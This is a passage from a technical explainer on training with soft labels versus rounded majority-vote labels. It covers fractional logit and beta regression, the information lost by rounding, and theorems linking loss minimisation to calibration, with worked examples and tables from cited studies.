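Papke and Wooldridge's result is about the mean of the labels, while Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham's is about their whole distribution. If a group of labels has an average of 0.7, the plain loss is lowest at q = 0.7 and the corrected loss is lowest at λ = 0.935. A continuous Bernoulli with λ = 0.935 has a mean of 0.7, so the two losses give the same estimate of the mean. It is a mistake to use the 0.7 from the plain loss as λ, because a continuous Bernoulli with λ = 0.7 has a mean of 0.57.

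An experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs supports this explanation. The model trained with the corrected loss scored 1,007, and the one trained with the plain loss scored 475. When Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham converted the second model's outputs from means to values of λ, its score rose to 916 without retraining. The conversion also closed part of the gap on MNIST. Some of the gap remained because an autoencoder's training objective also includes a penalty on the codes, and the two losses balance fit against that penalty differently.

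Adding the constant has not consistently helped models that only predict a mean in experiments. *The continuous categorical* (Gordon-Rodriguez, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham, 2020) extended it to more than two classes and tested it by training small networks on a larger network's predictions for MNIST. Accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.6% with the constant. In *Uses and Abuses of the Cross-Entropy Loss* (Gordon-Rodriguez, Pleiss and colleagues, 2020), networks learned to play Atari games by imitating the move probabilities of expert programs. The constant did not help in any of the four games, and in Pong the average score fell from 20.9 to 8.8. The researchers attribute this to rounding errors in the formula for the constant when the probabilities are nearly equal.

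### What the mean leaves out

If a model can't distinguish the comments in a group, labelling them all 0.5 leads to the same prediction as labelling half of them 0 and half 1. That prediction is the mean label, which doesn't show whether readers are split over every comment or always agree, as with the two websites where comment length was the model's only input.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. Either the scans with this prediction are ambiguous, or half of them clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish the two cases, since half the answers are yes in both.

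Two independent opinions per scan can distinguish ambiguous scans from scans with clear answers. If half of all opinions are yes, both doctors say yes to a quarter of the scans when every scan is equally ambiguous, and to half of them when every scan has a clear answer. Let p be the chance that a doctor says yes to a particular scan. The share of scans with two yes answers estimates the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average p gives an estimate of the variance of p across scans. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones.

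Ahdritz and colleagues make use of this by training models to predict the whole set of answers instead of the average. With two yes/no opinions, the model gives separate probabilities to zero, one and two yes answers. With ten readers per comment, it would give eleven probabilities, one for each possible number of yes answers. The method needs repeated labels, so it doesn't work for outcomes that occur only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers.

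### When to model the whole distribution

A predicted mean is enough to estimate how many employees will join a pension plan, but not the chance that participation will fall below 50%, which also depends on how widely the rates vary. Beta regression is the usual choice for this. It describes fractions by a mean μ and a precision φ, with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ). With a mean of 0.7, a precision of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.26, and a precision of 20 gives 0.10. Both μ and φ can depend on the features.

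Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses*, show how models with similar means can differ in their predictions of extreme values. In the experiment they analysed, Austrian school students, alone or in pairs, decided what share of their tokens to invest in a lottery with a positive expected return. The table covers older students, either boys playing alone or pairs with at least one boy.

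| | Mean share invested, individuals | Chance of investing over 95%, individuals | Mean share invested, pairs | Chance of investing over 95%, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.482 | 0.087 | 0.665 | 0.207 |
| Normal distribution | 0.461 | 0.023 | 0.675 | 0.131 |
| Beta regression | 0.492 | 0.125 | 0.700 | 0.249 |
| Extended beta regression | 0.471 | 0.072 | 0.686 | 0.185 |

Standard beta regression can't handle labels of exactly 0 or 1, where its density is usually zero or infinite. A common fix is to move all labels slightly towards the middle, but Kosmidis and Zeileis found that the size of the shift can change the conclusions. In a study of 44 children's reading scores, 13 of them perfect, the evidence that IQ mattered differently for dyslexic children ranged from weak to strong depending on the shift. Kosmidis and Zeileis's extended beta regression allows exact 0s and 1s.

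Beta regression is also riskier than fractional logit if only the mean matters. Papke and Wooldridge point out that its estimate of the mean can be wrong if the labels don't follow a beta distribution. A flexible neural network can also lower the loss without limit by placing an ever narrower peak on a single training label. Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues saw this instability with the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to several categories, when they predicted party vote shares in the 2019 British election. The average error of their neural network was 0.087 with the Dirichlet loss and 0.072 with the continuous categorical loss.

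Some 0s and 1s need a separate model. Williams (2019), in *Analyzing Proportions*, quotes the example of the share of working days that employees take off sick. An employee may have a share of zero because they stayed healthy that year or because they never report sick. If many employees never report sick, a zero-inflated model can be better. One part of the model predicts who has a share of zero, and another predicts the share for everyone else.

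For ratings, a model can predict the probability of each answer, such as "unsure" or "toxic", so the developer doesn't have to assign numbers to the answers before training. A moderator can choose the numbers later to calculate an average severity, or look only at the probability that a reader would choose "very toxic".

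## What is lost when soft labels are rounded to zero or one?

Rounding a vote fraction gives a six-to-four vote and a unanimous one the same label, 1. Developers round because some software accepts only hard labels, and often because the dataset includes only hard labels. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) point out in *How many labelers do you have?* that the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet publish one label per picture, even though several people judged each one. ImageNet's creators no longer have the individual votes.

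### The chance of a majority

A model trained on majority-vote labels, such as the baseline classifier in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), predicts the probability of the majority label. That probability depends on how many people vote.

Let p be the yes-rate of a comment, the share of a large pool of readers who would call it rude. If three randomly chosen readers vote, there are two ways to get a yes majority. All three say yes with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7, that makes 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number of voters m, the chance of a yes majority is the sum of

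C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m−k)

over every k above m/2, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of m.

| Yes-rate | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Ten voters give the same chances as nine if a coin decides ties.

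These chances are overconfident as predictions of a single reader's answer, and more so with more voters. If a developer rounds the labels, paying for nine votes per comment instead of three therefore makes the model worse calibrated to individual readers. With soft labels, the extra votes only make the label more precise, reducing the standard deviation of the vote fraction from 0.26 to 0.15.

A developer who knows the number of voters can try to work backwards from the model's prediction to the yes-rate. A prediction of 0.784 corresponds to a yes-rate of 0.70 with three voters, 0.66 with five and 0.625 with nine. But this works only if the model can distinguish comments with different yes-rates. If it cannot distinguish two comments with yes-rates of 0.5 and 0.9, their majority chances with nine voters are 0.5 and 0.999, so it predicts 0.75 for both. Working backwards from 0.75 gives a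 yes-rate of 0.61, although the average is 0.7.

Rounding can even reverse a yes/no answer. If a model can't distinguish three comments with vote fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, their average is 0.4, and a random reader will probably say no. The rounded labels are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67, so the model's answer becomes yes. This can't happen when the model can tell every comment apart, because a comment's chance of getting a yes majority is above 0.5 exactly when its yes-rate is.

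### Rounding as error correction

The same arithmetic favors rounding when the question has a correct answer. Suppose nine annotators identify the species of a bird, and each has an independent 0.7 chance of being right. The majority is right with probability 0.901, so rounding cuts the error rate of the labels from 30% to about 10%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out how error-prone annotators can be before majority vote stops being the optimal way to recover the true label.

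The vote fraction can be a poor estimate of the truth. Suppose two species are equally common and each annotator independently identifies the bird correctly 70% of the time. If seven of ten annotators say yes, the three no votes cancel three of the yes votes. The remaining four give odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. The vote fraction of 0.7 matches how often an annotator would say yes, but it is badly underconfident about the bird's species. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found the same underconfidence on average across 39 datasets.

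Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared training on separate votes with training on one combined label in *To Aggregate or Not?*, measuring error against the true labels. With cross-entropy, training on separate votes is equivalent to training on the vote fraction. Wei and colleagues derived an upper limit on each method's error. The limit is smaller for separate votes when annotators are few or often wrong, and smaller for the combined label otherwise, but the method with the smaller limit doesn't necessarily have the smaller error.

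Their analysis also assumes that an annotator's error rate depends only on the true answer, so every photograph of the same species is equally hard to label. A dissenting vote is then only noise, and there is little reason to keep it once the majority is reliable. In practice, a blurred photograph probably gets more dissenting votes than a sharp one. The vote fraction then indicates how close the photograph is to the boundary between the species, and rounding discards that information. Cheng and colleagues study this case, where some photographs are harder to label than others.

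### Direction and length

Cheng and colleagues consider n examples, each with m annotators' votes. Every example has a list of numerical features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. All annotators share the same true weights, and each independently votes yes with probability equal to the sigmoid of the logit. In the simplest version, the features are independent and normally distributed.

They compare two logistic regression estimates of the weights. The first minimises the average cross-entropy over all n × m votes, which equals soft-label cross-entropy on the vote fractions because the loss is linear in the label. The second minimises cross-entropy on the majority-vote labels, with ties broken by a coin flip.

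A set of weights has a direction and a length. The weights 3 and 4 have length 5, and the weights 6 and 8 have length 10 and the same direction. Doubling the weights doubles every logit, which makes the predictions more extreme but never moves one across 0.5. The yes/no answers therefore depend only on the direction of the weights, while their length determines how confident the predictions are.

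Given enough examples, training on vote fractions recovers both the direction and the length of the classifier's true weight vector. Training on majority-vote labels also recovers the direction, but makes the vector too long by a factor that grows like the square root of m, the number of votes per example.

The square root comes from the randomness of voting. When the logit z is close to 0, the sigmoid is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so the yes-rate is about 1/2 + z/4. Among m votes, the expected number of yes votes exceeds m/2 by about mz/4. The standard deviation of that number is about √m/2. Dividing one by the other gives the lead in standard deviations:

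(mz/4) / (√m/2) = √m × z/2

The chance of a yes majority therefore depends on z only through √m × z. As the logit rises, it climbs about three times as fast with nine voters as with one, and ten times as fast with 100. Logistic regression can reproduce a steeper curve only with larger weights.

For normally distributed features, solving Cheng and colleagues' equation for the length gives a factor of about 0.91√m when the number of voters, m, is large. The approximation already works well for nine voters, where the factor is about 2.7. Multiplying the rude comment's logit of 0.847 by this factor raises the prediction from 0.7 to 0.909, close to the exact majority probability of 0.901.

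### Why only close votes still carry information

Rounding also makes the estimated direction less certain. With m votes on each of n examples, and n large, the variance of the estimated direction is proportional to 1/(nm) for vote fractions and to 1/(n√m) for majority-vote labels. Ignoring constants, going from one vote per example to 100 reduces the variance as much as collecting 100 times as many examples if the developer keeps the fractions, but only as much as collecting ten times as many if the developer rounds them.

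A label is informative only if it could have come out differently. Suppose 25 people vote on a comment, each with a 0.9 chance of voting yes. The majority is practically certain to vote yes, as it would be if the chance were 0.95. A rounded label of 1 therefore can't help distinguish the two chances, but the count of yes votes can.

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number, here the logit. One vote contains p(1 − p) of information, and m votes contain mp(1 − p). A majority-vote label that is 1 with probability r contains s²/(r(1 − r)), where s is the derivative of r with respect to the logit. The table gives the share of the votes' information that remains after rounding.

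| Yes-rate | 3 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 2% | under 0.001% |

When voters are equally likely to say yes or no, the majority-vote label keeps about two thirds of the information in their votes, however many people vote. At any other yes-rate, the fraction it keeps falls toward zero as voters are added. With m voters, the majority is in doubt only when the yes-rate is within roughly 1/√m of 0.5. If the features are normally distributed, the share of examples in that band is also proportional to 1/√m. A dataset of n examples therefore keeps about n × m/√m = n√m votes' worth of information out of nm.

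How much rounding loses depends on how many examples are disputed. Cheng and colleagues describe the share of examples with a yes-rate within a small distance ε of 0.5 as proportional to ε^β. This share is large when β is near 0 and tiny when β is high. Normally distributed features have β = 1.

| Exponent β | Direction variance with vote fractions | Direction variance with majority-vote labels |
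|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1/m | close to 1/m |
| 1 | 1/m | 1/√m |
| 2 | 1/m | does not fall as m grows |
| 3 | 1/m | grows like √m |

Rounding soft labels does little harm on very noisy problems but a lot on easy ones. When few examples are disputed, a straight boundary can separate nearly all the 1s from the 0s after rounding. The weights can then grow without limit, just as the logit of a single example with a hard label can.

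Cheng and colleagues prove two limits on how well a developer can correct the length of the weight vector after rounding the labels. If the number of voters and the curve that links logits to yes-rates are unknown, no method can recover the length from majority-vote labels, because any length fits the data equally well with some other curve. Even when both are known, the variance of the best possible estimate of the length increases with the number of voters. The close votes show where the boundary is but little about how quickly opinion changes further away from it.

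### When the model of the annotators is wrong

So far, the yes-rate has been exactly the sigmoid of a weighted sum. Now suppose one annotator in five doesn't read the comments and answers at random. The yes-rate then stays between 0.1 and 0.9, and no choice of weights makes the sigmoid match it.

Majority vote is more robust to this kind of error, known as misspecification. The mismatch between the sigmoid and the true curve is the same in every vote, so collecting more votes per example (m) doesn't average it out. With vote fractions, the variance of the direction stops falling as m grows, and only more examples can reduce it, but with majority-vote labels and normally distributed features, the variance keeps falling like 1/√m. The majority's answer depends mostly on which side of 0.5 the yes-rate lies, and the random answers don't change that.

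The weights learned from majority-vote labels still grow like √m, so the predictions remain uncalibrated. The advantage applies only to the yes/no answers, and it requires all annotators to share the same boundary. If most annotators mislabel the same comments, the majority vote mislabels them too.

Rounding can make sense for a developer who needs only yes/no answers and has dozens of votes per example from annotators of doubtful quality. But Cheng and colleagues also describe estimating the true curve, or each annotator's reliability, from the data and then using that estimate to train on all the votes. If the estimates approach the truth as the data grow, the variance of the direction again falls as 1/m.

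### Tests on birds and small photographs

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar species, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak. Each photograph has 39 labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A neural network trained on other images turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers compressed to 25. They then fitted logistic regression using between 1 and 35 labels per photograph, either keeping all of those labels or taking only the majority, and tested it on photographs left out of training. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

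Both methods made fewer classification errors as the number of votes grew, but the model trained on all the votes was clearly more accurate and better calibrated. The test measured accuracy and calibration against the workers' votes, so it shows how well each model predicts a worker's answer but doesn't establish which is better at identifying the bird. The 100 repetitions also reused the same 108 photographs, so they give little information about how much the result would vary with other photographs.

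The second test used the 10,000 photographs of CIFAR-10H. The researchers turned its ten categories into ten yes/no questions, such as "cat or not?". On the full set, the two methods hardly differed. More than 80% of the photographs had a unanimous label, and for those the vote fraction and the majority-vote label are the same number. The researchers then kept only the 441 photographs where at most 90% of annotators agreed. On these, both methods again improved with more votes, but the majority-vote method improved less.

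The result on the full set qualifies the prediction that rounding does the most harm on easy problems. In the theory, even a clear case gets an occasional dissenting vote, which gives the model information about how clear the case is. When all 50 people agree, the label is already zero or one, so rounding changes nothing. A developer can check for this before training by counting the unanimous examples.

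A third test used all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and simulated annotators whose accuracy the researchers could adjust. Training on all the votes gave the fewest errors, beating Dawid–Skene and GLAD, two methods that estimate the annotators' reliability before combining their votes. Both methods beat majority vote, and did better still when the researchers trained on these methods' estimated probabilities instead of rounding them. The simulation gave training on all the votes an advantage, however, because the simulated annotators followed exactly the kind of model that the researchers then fitted.

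### Rounding another model's estimates

Developers also round probabilities that come from a model. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (Xia and Wainwright, 2024) studies cases where only a few examples have labels, but every example has extra information that won't be available when the final model is used. A first model learns from the labelled examples and uses the extra information to estimate the missing labels. The final model then trains on both the real and estimated labels, without the extra information.

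Rounding soft labels can bias a model's predictions. Suppose an online shop wants to predict whether a visitor will buy a product before showing it to them. The shop has records of which past visitors clicked on the product, so a first model uses the clicks to estimate each visitor's chance of buying. These estimates become the soft labels for a final model, which doesn't use clicks. Among visitors of a certain type, half click, 60% of those who click buy, and nobody buys without clicking, so the true chance of a purchase is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A perfect first model gives 0.6 to visitors who clicked and 0 to the rest. Rounding turns the 0.6 into 1, which raises the average label from 0.3 to 0.5, and the final model learns to predict 0.5. If only 40% of those who click buy, rounding turns every label into 0, and the final model predicts 0 instead of 0.2.

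If a share c of visitors click and a share b of those visitors then buy, rounding adds c(1 − b) to the prediction when b is at least 0.5 and subtracts cb when b is lower. The error is largest when b is close to 0.5.

Xia and Wainwright's alternative is to draw each missing label at random, using the first model's probability, so the average label is 0.3, as it should be. The random draws do no lasting harm, according to their theorem, which bounds the final model's error by the sum of three terms: the error it would have if every label were real, a small term for chance fluctuations, and the gap between the average estimated label and the true probability for each input. If the first model is perfect, random draws make that last gap zero, but rounding doesn't.

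The theorem assumes that the labels are missing at random and that the loss meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions. The comparison of rounding with random draws also assumes a perfect first model, but the pattern was the same in a simulation where the first model learned from 200 labelled examples out of 1,000. Rounding did the most damage when the probabilities were close to 0.5.

In a test on real data, the final model was slightly more accurate with rounded labels than with randomly drawn ones. Xia and Wainwright used records of 709 emergency visits for heart attacks to predict which patients would have another cardiovascular emergency within six months. The extra information was the medication at a follow-up visit. They hid most of the labels and estimated them again. The result doesn't contradict the theory, which is about calibration, because the test measured only accuracy.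 The test also didn't include fractional labels, which would have avoided the noise that random draws add.

### Do soft labels need a smaller network?

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) ask whether a small network can learn from soft labels what only a larger one can learn from hard labels. Their soft labels come from a teacher model instead of annotators. They calculate how many hidden-layer neurons are enough to bring the average classification error during training below a target ε.

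The answer depends on the margin γ, which measures how clearly an infinitely wide version of the network could separate the two classes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the sufficient number of neurons is

- 1/(γ²ε) with soft labels
- 1/γ⁴ with hard labels

The number for soft labels is smaller when γ² is smaller than ε, so soft labels have the advantage when the classes are hard to separate. For a margin γ of 0.01 and a target error ε of 5%, the formulas give 200,000 for soft labels and 100 million for rounded labels.

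The proof requires fewer neurons for soft labels because a soft label has a finite target logit. In the proof, the network can reach that logit with its weights moving only a short distance from their random starting values. Training on hard labels keeps pushing the logits up or down, so the proof has to let the weights move further, about 81 times as far with a margin of 0.1 and a target loss of 0.05. The further the weights can move, the more neurons the proof requires to keep the network's behaviour predictable.

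The theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where training changes only that layer's weights and pulls them back whenever they stray too far from their starting values. The classes must be separable, and the soft labels must come from an ideal, infinitely wide teacher that separates them. The theorem covers errors on the training data and guarantees nothing about new examples or calibration. It also doesn't prove that hard labels need a larger network, because both formulas give numbers of neurons that are sufficient but may not be necessary.

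Experiments with much smaller networks do fit the prediction. Mandal and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is greater than 4, using either the true answers or the outputs of a 512-neuron teacher as labels. For an easier version of the task, they left out the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, some of which look alike.

| Digits | Neurons | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft labels |
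|---|---|---|---|
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 8 | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 4 | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| All | 8 | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| All | 4 | 88.8% | 95.6% |

Soft labels helped most when the network was smallest and the task hardest. In a second experiment, with deeper networks and photographs of cats and dogs, soft labels helped more when the researchers added noise to the photographs.

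## Does minimising the loss guarantee calibration?

No, a model can reach the lowest cross-entropy that its design allows and still be badly miscalibrated. The usual argument for a guarantee relies on the conditional mean, which minimises cross-entropy and is calibrated. Training may not find it, because the model can express only some predictors and the loss is computed on a finite set of examples.

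Błasiok and colleagues describe the belief that minimising the loss guarantees calibration as folklore. They cite the example of scikit-learn's user guide, which claimed that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it directly minimises cross-entropy.

### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

The counterexample has a single feature, x. Half of the examples have label 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have label 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Every label is 0 when x is below −1, and every label is 1 when x is above 1. Between −1 and 1, the two labels are equally common, so the conditional mean of the label is 0.5.

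Logistic regression can't reproduce these three steps, because its logit has to be a weight times x plus a constant. The loss is lowest with a weight of about 1.45 and a constant of 0.

| Feature x | Prediction | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

The model is overconfident for predictions between 0.19 and 0.81 and underconfident outside that range. On average, its predictions differ from the share of ones by 0.12. More data would not help, since the model already has the best weights for the whole population.

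With a weight of 0, logistic regression predicts 0.5 for everything, which is perfectly calibrated here. But that model has a loss of 0.693, and the miscalibrated one has a loss of 0.424, so training moves away from calibration. Predicting the conditional mean would give a loss of 0.347.

Soft labels make no difference. Suppose x is some feature of a comment, and readers split evenly over every comment with x between −1 and 1 and agree on the rest. The vote fractions are then 0, 0.5 and 1. The average label at each x is the same as before, so logistic regression learns the same weights.

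### The post-processing theorem

Replacing every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every lower one with 0 and every higher one with 1 cuts this model's loss from 0.424 to 0.347. The adjustment depends only on the prediction, not on x. Błasiok and colleagues prove that an adjustment of this kind exists for every miscalibrated model. For cross-entropy and similar losses, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss.

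An adjustment has to move all examples with the same prediction together, and their loss is lowest when the new prediction equals their average label. If the prediction is 0.9 and the average label is 0.7, moving the prediction to 0.7 lowers the group's average loss by 0.154, the KL divergence between the two. If every group's average label already equals its prediction, no adjustment can lower the loss.

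No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the useful version of the theorem is approximate. It measures miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008:

smCE = the maximum over ψ of E[ψ(q) × (y − q)]

Here E is the average over the data, and ψ can be any function whose values and slope both stay between −1 and 1. ψ gives positive weight to predictions that are too low and negative weight to those that are too high, as far as its limited slope allows. Because ψ can't jump, a tiny change in the predictions causes only a tiny change in the smooth calibration error.

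The limit on the slope also keeps the measure small when nearby predictions have opposite errors. For the logistic regression above, the smooth calibration error is only about 0.012, a tenth of the average gap. Predictions of 0.80 are too high and predictions of 0.82 are too low, and a smooth ψ has to give both nearly the same weight, so the errors largely cancel.

For squared error, the theorem considers adjustments that add η(q) to the prediction, where η also has a slope between −1 and 1. Let G be the largest reduction in expected loss that such an adjustment can achieve. Then

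smCE² ≤ G ≤ 2 × smCE

The left half has a short proof. Let s be the smooth calibration error and ψ the function that attains it. Adding s × ψ(q) to every prediction changes the expected squared error by −2s² + s² × E[ψ(q)²], which is at most −s². If a model's smooth calibration error is 0.1, this adjustment therefore reduces its expected squared error by at least 0.01.

For cross-entropy, the adjustment applies to the logit, with the same limit on the slope, and can move it by at most 4. If G is now the largest reduction in cross-entropy, then

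smCE ≤ √(G/2)

So if no such adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. In the other direction, G is at most four times a version of the error that Błasiok and colleagues define on logits. The limit of 4 prevents a few extreme predictions from dominating. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common, with yes-rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and a model predicts almost exactly 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Its smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but its cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large.

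A predictor is nearly calibrated if and only if no gentle adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. It doesn't have to be the best possible predictor, or even a good one.

### The same theorem for soft labels

Błasiok and colleagues prove the theorem for labels of 0 and 1, but it extends to soft labels. If we replace each soft label y with a hard label that is 1 with probability y, every predictor keeps the same expected loss, both before and after any adjustment, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. The smooth calibration error doesn't change either, because the expression inside it is also linear in the label. Since the theorem holds for the hard labels, it also holds for the soft ones.

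Calibration depends only on the average label at each prediction. If comments with a prediction of 0.7 have an average label of 0.7, changing their shared prediction would not lower the loss, however much the individual labels vary.

### Models that can adjust themselves

The theorem explains why some kinds of model tend to be calibrated on the data used to minimise their loss. A decision tree sorts examples into leaves and gives each leaf one prediction. Adjusting its outputs only changes the leaf predictions, and training could have made the same change. Logistic regression can't reproduce an adjustment that bends its output curve, because the logit would no longer be a weighted sum of the features.

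A deep neural network is more like the tree, because a few extra layers can compute a gentle adjustment. A network trained until no such adjustment would lower the loss much should therefore be nearly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as an intuition and say they have no proof that ordinary training reaches that point. They prove a related result for squared error. Suppose training minimises the loss plus λ times some measure of the model's complexity, the family of models contains every gentle adjustment of its members, and an adjustment raises the complexity by at most 1. The model that minimises this sum then has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ.

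### Overfitting

The argument above concerns the expected loss on the population, which a developer can't observe. Training minimises the loss on the training examples, and a large network can make that loss very small while the loss on new examples stays high. An adjustment to the predictions that doesn't reduce the training loss may then greatly reduce the loss on new data.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that networks are often very well calibrated on their training sets throughout training. In their experiments, calibration error rose from training to test data by no more than classification error did. They add that if a network large enough to fit all its training data is trained on hard labels forever, its predictions approach 0 and 1. Its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between predictions and observed frequencies)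 on new data then approaches its error rate, so a network that gets 8% of new cases wrong ends up with an ECE of 0.08. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that with Muon, a recent method for updating weights, ECE dropped to nearly zero on the training images but stayed high on test images.

Błasiok and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why older and newer networks differ in calibration. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly and were overconfident. Many newer models train on so much data that lowering the training loss is practically the same as lowering the loss on new examples.

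Soft labels reduce the harm that memorising labels does to calibration, but they don't prevent it. In *Distilling Double Descent* (2021), networks trained on hard labels eventually memorised them, and the entropy of their predictions on the training set fell. Soft labels have finite target logits, so fitting them doesn't drive the entropy to zero. But a large network can still reproduce each soft label exactly, including any random error in it.

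If ten readers vote on each of many comments that half of all readers would call rude, the fractions of yes votes will scatter around 0.5, and values of 0.3 and 0.7 will be common. A model that gives each new comment of this kind the label of the most similar training comment is a crude stand-in for an overfitted network. Its predictions match the training labels perfectly, but on new comments they miss the true yes-rate of 0.5 by 0.12 on average. This soft-label model is overconfident, though much less so than a model that memorises majority-vote labels, which predicts 0 or 1 and misses by 0.5.

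Soft labels can carry noise from one model to another. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a network memorised data that had no pattern to learn. A second network, trained on the first network's soft labels for some of the examples, recovered some of the memorised answers for examples it had never seen.

### Regularised training

Regularisation is the standard defence against overfitting, and Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove that a common form of it also controls calibration. L2 regularisation adds λ times the squared size of the model to the training loss. Fujisawa and Futami studied kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with every training example. For kernel logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, their bound on the smooth calibration error for new data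 is roughly

√λ + 30/√(nλ)

where n is the number of training examples. This assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the similarity between two inputs is at most 1, and it leaves out a small term for bad luck in the sample. The first part limits the error on the training data and grows with λ. The second limits the difference between training data and new data and shrinks with λ, because stronger regularisation leaves less room to overfit.

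The bound is still too loose to be useful in practice. With a million examples and the best λ (about 0.03), it is 0.35, which a very poorly calibrated model could satisfy.

The proof also needs the family of models to contain every gentle adjustment of its members, as in the earlier result. Fujisawa and Futami show that this holds for the common Laplace kernel when there is a single input feature. It fails for the Laplace kernel with more features, and for the popular Gaussian kernel with any number. For those cases they prove a weaker bound that shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

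The single-feature case is useful for recalibration, in which a second, small model learns from held-out examples to correct the first model's predictions. Its only input is the first model's output. In tests on two image datasets, the smooth calibration error fell as the number of held-out examples grew.

In an experiment with artificial data, the error was high when λ was very small, fell to a minimum as λ increased, and then rose again. For kernel logistic regression, the error fell a second time when λ became extremely large. By then the model was predicting the base rate for every input, which is calibrated but useless for telling inputs apart.

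### Near calibration and decisions

When the smooth calibration error is small, a small average change to the predictions and labels is enough to make the data perfectly calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the smallest such change is between half and twice the smooth calibration error. For the logistic regression with an error of 0.012, an average change of at most 0.024 would be enough. The paper also shows that changing only the predictions works just as well.

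But a model can be close to a calibrated predictor and still be unsafe to act on. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, one that always has the label 0 and one that always has the label 1. Suppose a model predicts 0.51 for the first and 0.49 for the second. Changing both predictions to 0.5, a shift of only 0.01 each, would make the model perfectly calibrated, and its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005. Yet anyone who applies a threshold of 0.5 will be wrong every time. Replacing q with 1 − q would make every decision right, but the post-processing theorem doesn't cover adjustments that steep.

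Their remedy is to add random noise to each prediction before deciding. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, then no adjustment of the noisy predictions, however steep, can improve the average result by more than a constant times

σ + smCE/σ

This holds for every proper loss with bounded values, including the one that counts wrong decisions at a threshold. Setting σ to the square root of the smooth calibration error balances the two terms. In the example, noise much larger than 0.01 puts each prediction above or below 0.5 about equally often, so about half of the decisions are wrong instead of all of them, which is no better than a coin flip. The post-processing theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker than it seems, since a model that passes its test may still mislead people whose threshold lies among closely packed predictions.

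### Weighting the positives

Some common changes to the loss break calibration even for a model that finds the exact minimum. One is weighting the positives, as PyTorch's *pos_weight* does: a weight of 3 moves the rude comment's target from 0.7 to 0.875. On the logit scale, a weight of w adds log w, here 1.10, to every target. The inverse correction is

y = q / (q + w(1 − q))

The distortion is largest when positives are rare, which is when developers use large weights. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were positive. One of their settings weighted positives 99 to 1, which turns a true probability of 0.02 into a prediction of 0.67. Only the unweighted model was calibrated without correction, but the weighted models' errors matched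 the formula almost exactly, and the inverse correction restored their calibration. The researchers averaged the predictions of several networks to reduce random variation, which probably helped the fit.

If a correction will undo the weights, they may not be worth using. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues compared training with the 99-to-1 weights against training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards. They scored both methods on the weighted loss, which should favour the first. On the pneumonia task, the second method had the lower loss at every stage of training and in every run. Autor and colleagues argue that the weights push nearly all predictions towards 1, where learning to tell one patient from another reduces the loss very little.

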